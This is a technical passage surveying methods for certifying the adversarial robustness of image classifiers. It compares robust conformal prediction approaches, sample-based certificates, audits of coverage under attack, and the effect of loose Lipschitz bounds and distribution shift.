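CAS, a 2024 method by Zargarbashi and others, gets tighter bounds by using the whole distribution of noisy scores. In the ImageNet test by Massena and colleagues, it used 1,024 noisy copies per image and took 7.9 seconds, about 660 times as long as lip-rcp. Every CAS prediction set contained all 1,000 classes. CAS ran on only 500 images, but lip-rcp's sets still averaged 118.5 classes with that many, so the sample size doesn't explain the difference. The test may have put smoothing at a disadvantage, since the ResNet50 used with CAS seems to have been trained without added noise.

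Newer smoothing methods need far fewer copies. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, present RCP1, which evaluates the network on one noisy copy of each image. They report sets similar in size to those of BinCP, an earlier method that needs at least 70 to 110 copies. RCP1 runs ordinary conformal prediction on the noisy copies but aims for a higher coverage, 1 − α′, chosen so that

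Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α′) − r/σ) = 1 − α.

For 90% coverage under attacks of size 0.25 with σ = 0.5, the method calibrates for 96.3% coverage. For attacks of size 1, it must calibrate for 99.95%, which requires nearly 2,000 calibration images to get a finite threshold.

The proof starts with one image whose set contains the true class for a share β of noise draws. The smoothing bound guarantees that this share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ) after the attack. This function of β is convex, so its average over images is at least its value at the average β. The average β is at least 1 − α′.

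The coverage of RCP1 therefore also averages over the noise. The methods with deterministic bounds ensure that any image covered before an attack stays covered, whereas RCP1 ensures only that enough images are covered on average. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break RCP1's guarantee.

Verifiers are a third source of bounds. VRCP, which Jeary and others introduced in 2024, uses a verifier to compute a proven bound on the score over the ball around an image. The VRCP-I version runs the verifier on every new image, while the VRCP-C version runs it only on the calibration images. The next table shows the work required for 4,750 calibration images and 4,750 test images, the same numbers as in one of the CIFAR-10 timing experiments by Massena and colleagues.

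| Method | Source of the bound | Calibration | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS, 1,024 copies | noise | 4.9 million evaluations | 4.9 million evaluations |
| RCP1 | noise | 4,750 evaluations | 4,750 evaluations |
| VRCP-I | verifier | 4,750 evaluations | 4,750 verifier runs |
| VRCP-C | verifier | 4,750 verifier runs | 4,750 evaluations |
| lip-rcp | Lipschitz bound | 4,750 evaluations | 4,750 evaluations |

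Massena and colleagues couldn't run VRCP on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, they found that lip-rcp gave smaller prediction sets than the other methods they tested, which did not include RCP1. But each type of method used a different network, which may explain part of the difference. Verifiers also work for the maximum-coordinate distance, whereas lip-rcp as published covers only Euclidean distance.

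### Certificates that may sometimes be wrong

A sample can also replace part of the proof for each image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the smoothing certificate with ProxC, a rule that takes little compute. A simple version approves an image if the network's top score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. The method sets the threshold on calibration images so that, on average, at most a share α of images are approved even though an attack has changed their prediction.

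On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, smoothing with 2,000 noisy copies certified 70.1% of predictions as stable, and 56.1% of images were both certified and correct. With α = 0.05, ProxC approved 56.1% of predictions (the matching figure is a coincidence) using 51 copies, 50 of which determine the predicted class. A variant that runs the full certificate whenever the 51-copy rule rejects an image approved 72.4%, using 829 copies on average.

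This guarantee is weaker than the joint claim at the start of the section, because approval doesn't prove anything about an individual image. If 56% of images are approved and 5% of all images are false approvals, about 9% of the approved images have a changed prediction. ProxC may suit a system that can tolerate such errors, but not one that has to justify each approval.

### Auditing ordinary prediction sets

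A user who wants to keep the smaller ordinary sets can measure how much coverage an attack could remove. In the audit by Massena and colleagues, the tester first calibrates the threshold q as usual, then draws m new labelled images. An image counts as safe at attack size r if its true class satisfies

s(x, y) + Kr ≤ q,

because no attack of that size can then push the true class out of the set. A binomial lower bound on the share of safe images is also a lower bound on coverage under attack.

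The audit can cover all attack sizes at once. The true share of safe images can only fall as r grows, so it is enough to prove the bound at no more than m − 1 values of r, spaced so that the share changes by at most 1/m between them. Massena and colleagues divide δ by 2(m − 1) to do this, with the factor of 2 paying for an additional upper bound on coverage. Suppose that 4,500 of 5,000 images are safe at some r. At 99.99% confidence, coverage under attack is at least 88.3% if the tester chose only this r in advance, and at least 87.4% if the bound has to hold for every r. (The second figure includes the 1/m, or 0.02 points, that the proof in the paper's appendix requires but its main theorem omits.)

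The proof requires these new images. Massena and colleagues found that Gendler and others, and later Zargarbashi and others in 2024, computed similar bounds from the same calibration images that set the threshold. This is another case of reusing test data, and it invalidates their proofs.

In 20 repetitions on CIFAR-10, each with 3,000 calibration images and 5,000 audit images, the Lipschitz bound gave a less pessimistic audit than the CROWN verifier. This comparison again used a different network for each method. The Lipschitz audit was also fast enough for ImageNet, where it used 35,000 audit images.

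A Lipschitz bound also limits the damage from an attacker who alters the calibration images. If the attacker changes each image by at most r, every calibration score changes by at most Kr, and so does the threshold. Adding another Kr to the threshold restores the guarantee. Massena and colleagues use linear programming to compute a smaller correction for an attacker who can alter only a few images.

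### Robustness at each level of the network's confidence

The procedures so far treat all predictions alike, but a user may act only on those the network makes with high confidence. Confidence here means the softmax probability of the predicted class, not the confidence level of a statistical bound.

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) uses a single sample of images to bound robustness at every level of the network's confidence. It treats each image as a point in a plane, with coordinates given by the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest change of prediction, as measured by some local robustness check. A claim such as "predictions with confidence of at least 0.9 are stable up to distance 0.1" is false for the images in the quadrant where confidence is at least 0.9 and the distance is below 0.1.

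An epsilon-net, or ε-net, is a set of points that includes at least one from every such quadrant with probability ε or more. If the sample is an ε-net and a quadrant contains none of its points, that quadrant must have probability below ε. The tester can therefore choose the quadrant after seeing the results. A sample of N independent images is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ/2 if

N ≥ (2/(ε ln 2)) · (ln(2/δ) + 2 ln(2N)),

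apart from a negligible term. The other δ/2 covers a bound on how often the network reaches a given confidence. The factor of 2 before ln(2N) is the VC dimension of the quadrants.

For δ = 0.01, the sample needs 989,534 images at ε = 0.0001 and 31,635 at ε = 0.0025. The sample size does not depend on the input dimension, the number of classes or the network, because the method reduces every image to two numbers. However, the time for each robustness check does depend on the network.

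A claim about one quadrant chosen in advance needs only about 46,000 images for ε = 0.0001 at 99% confidence. The formula is also conservative. At most two sample points determine the sides of any largest empty quadrant, so there are only about N² quadrants to consider. Adding up the probabilities that the sample misses each one shows that about 306,000 images are enough for all of them.

Confident predictions may be rare, so Blohm and colleagues also bound the share of them that are not robust. They use the same sample to find the confidence levels that the network reaches on at least a fraction p_min of images. Among images at or above such a level, the share in the empty quadrant is below ε/p_min, which is 1% for ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01.

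The meaning of the result depends on the robustness check. One of the checks, projected gradient descent, is an attack that searches for a nearby failure and may miss the closest one, so the result limits only how often that attack succeeds. Another check, auto_LiRPA, is a verifier that proves a lower bound on the distance to the nearest failure, so the result covers every change within that proven distance.

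In 211 of 230 runs on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the test images were consistent with the bounds. In the worst case, 1.7% of confident predictions broke a bound, instead of the permitted 1%. Some violations may come from the sampling. CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000 images, so Blohm and colleagues produced their sample by adding Gaussian noise to validation images. The nearly one million noisy copies aren't independent draws from the distribution of photographs, because they come from a much smaller set of images.

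A global Lipschitz bound gives a similar guarantee without any sample. If the network's confidence is at least κ, its margin is at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)), so the certified radius is at least

ln(κ/(1 − κ)) / (√2 L).

For κ = 0.99 this is 0.10 with L = 32, but only 0.00006 with L = 59,049. The sample is therefore most useful when no small L is available. However, its guarantee covers only images drawn from the distribution, so unlike the Lipschitz formula, it does not apply to an image that an attacker has already altered, even if confidence on that image is high.

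### Weighting regions by their probability

An earlier approach replaced the random sample with a model of the input distribution. In 2020, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, proposed to prove that two random inputs x and x′ satisfy

P(‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ k‖x − x′‖ given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r) ≥ 1 − ε.

The inputs come from a generator, a network that turns Gaussian random numbers into images. The PROLIP algorithm takes a small box of these random numbers and computes a box that contains all the resulting images. It then bounds the classifier's Lipschitz constant on the box of images and calculates the probability that two draws of random numbers both fall in the original box. A full proof would require adding up the probabilities of boxes with a small enough local bound.

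This calculation has no sampling error, so it needs no confidence level. But it assumes that the generator reproduces the real distribution. A generator that takes 100 random numbers as input produces images on a set of at most 100 dimensions, and real photographs may almost never lie exactly on that set. The total variation distance between the two distributions could then be close to 1, and the calculated probability would imply nothing about real photographs. Using a random sample of real images avoids this assumption.

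Mangal and colleagues tested PROLIP on single boxes but only sketched the search for a full proof. On a small CIFAR-10 classifier, the local bounds were between 181,000 and 325,000 for boxes that extend 0.00001 in each direction. At 0.001 they reached 421,800, which is the bound for the whole range of images. For a larger classifier, the bound for the whole range was 8 × 10¹⁴.

The boxes are also far too small to cover a useful share of the distribution. In 100 dimensions, a box that extends 0.1 on either side of its center along each axis has a Gaussian probability of at most about 10⁻¹¹⁰, so covering even 1% of the distribution takes more than 10¹⁰⁷ boxes. This is the same covering problem as before, but in the space of the generator's random numbers.

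### Loose bounds and shifted inputs

A loose Lipschitz bound can make a joint claim useless. If L doubled for the best LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 would fall from 81.7% to 68.6%, which is its current value at 72/255. Tripling L would reduce it to 55.8%. With L = 8 × 10¹⁴, no image would pass at any realistic margin, and the binomial lower bound would be zero however many images the tester drew. In robust conformal prediction, the same L would put all ten classes in every prediction set.

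If L is too small, too many images pass, and drawing more images doesn't reveal the error because each one is checked with the same L.

Distribution shift affects the share but not the individual certificates. The share can fall by at most the total variation distance V between the old and new distributions. With V = 0.1, the 40.3% in the first example becomes 30.3%.

The guarantee for confident predictions is more sensitive because it concerns a small group. Blohm and colleagues show that the bound ε/p_min becomes

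(ε + V)/(p_min − V).

For ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, the bound rises from 1% at V = 0 to 12% at V = 0.001, and it exceeds 100% at V = 0.005.

The old share may no longer apply, but the user can still compute a certified radius for each new image without knowing its label. A random sample of images from actual use therefore gives a new binomial bound on the share of stable predictions, and a sharp drop in that share is a sign of distribution shift. Checking whether the stable predictions are correct still requires labels.
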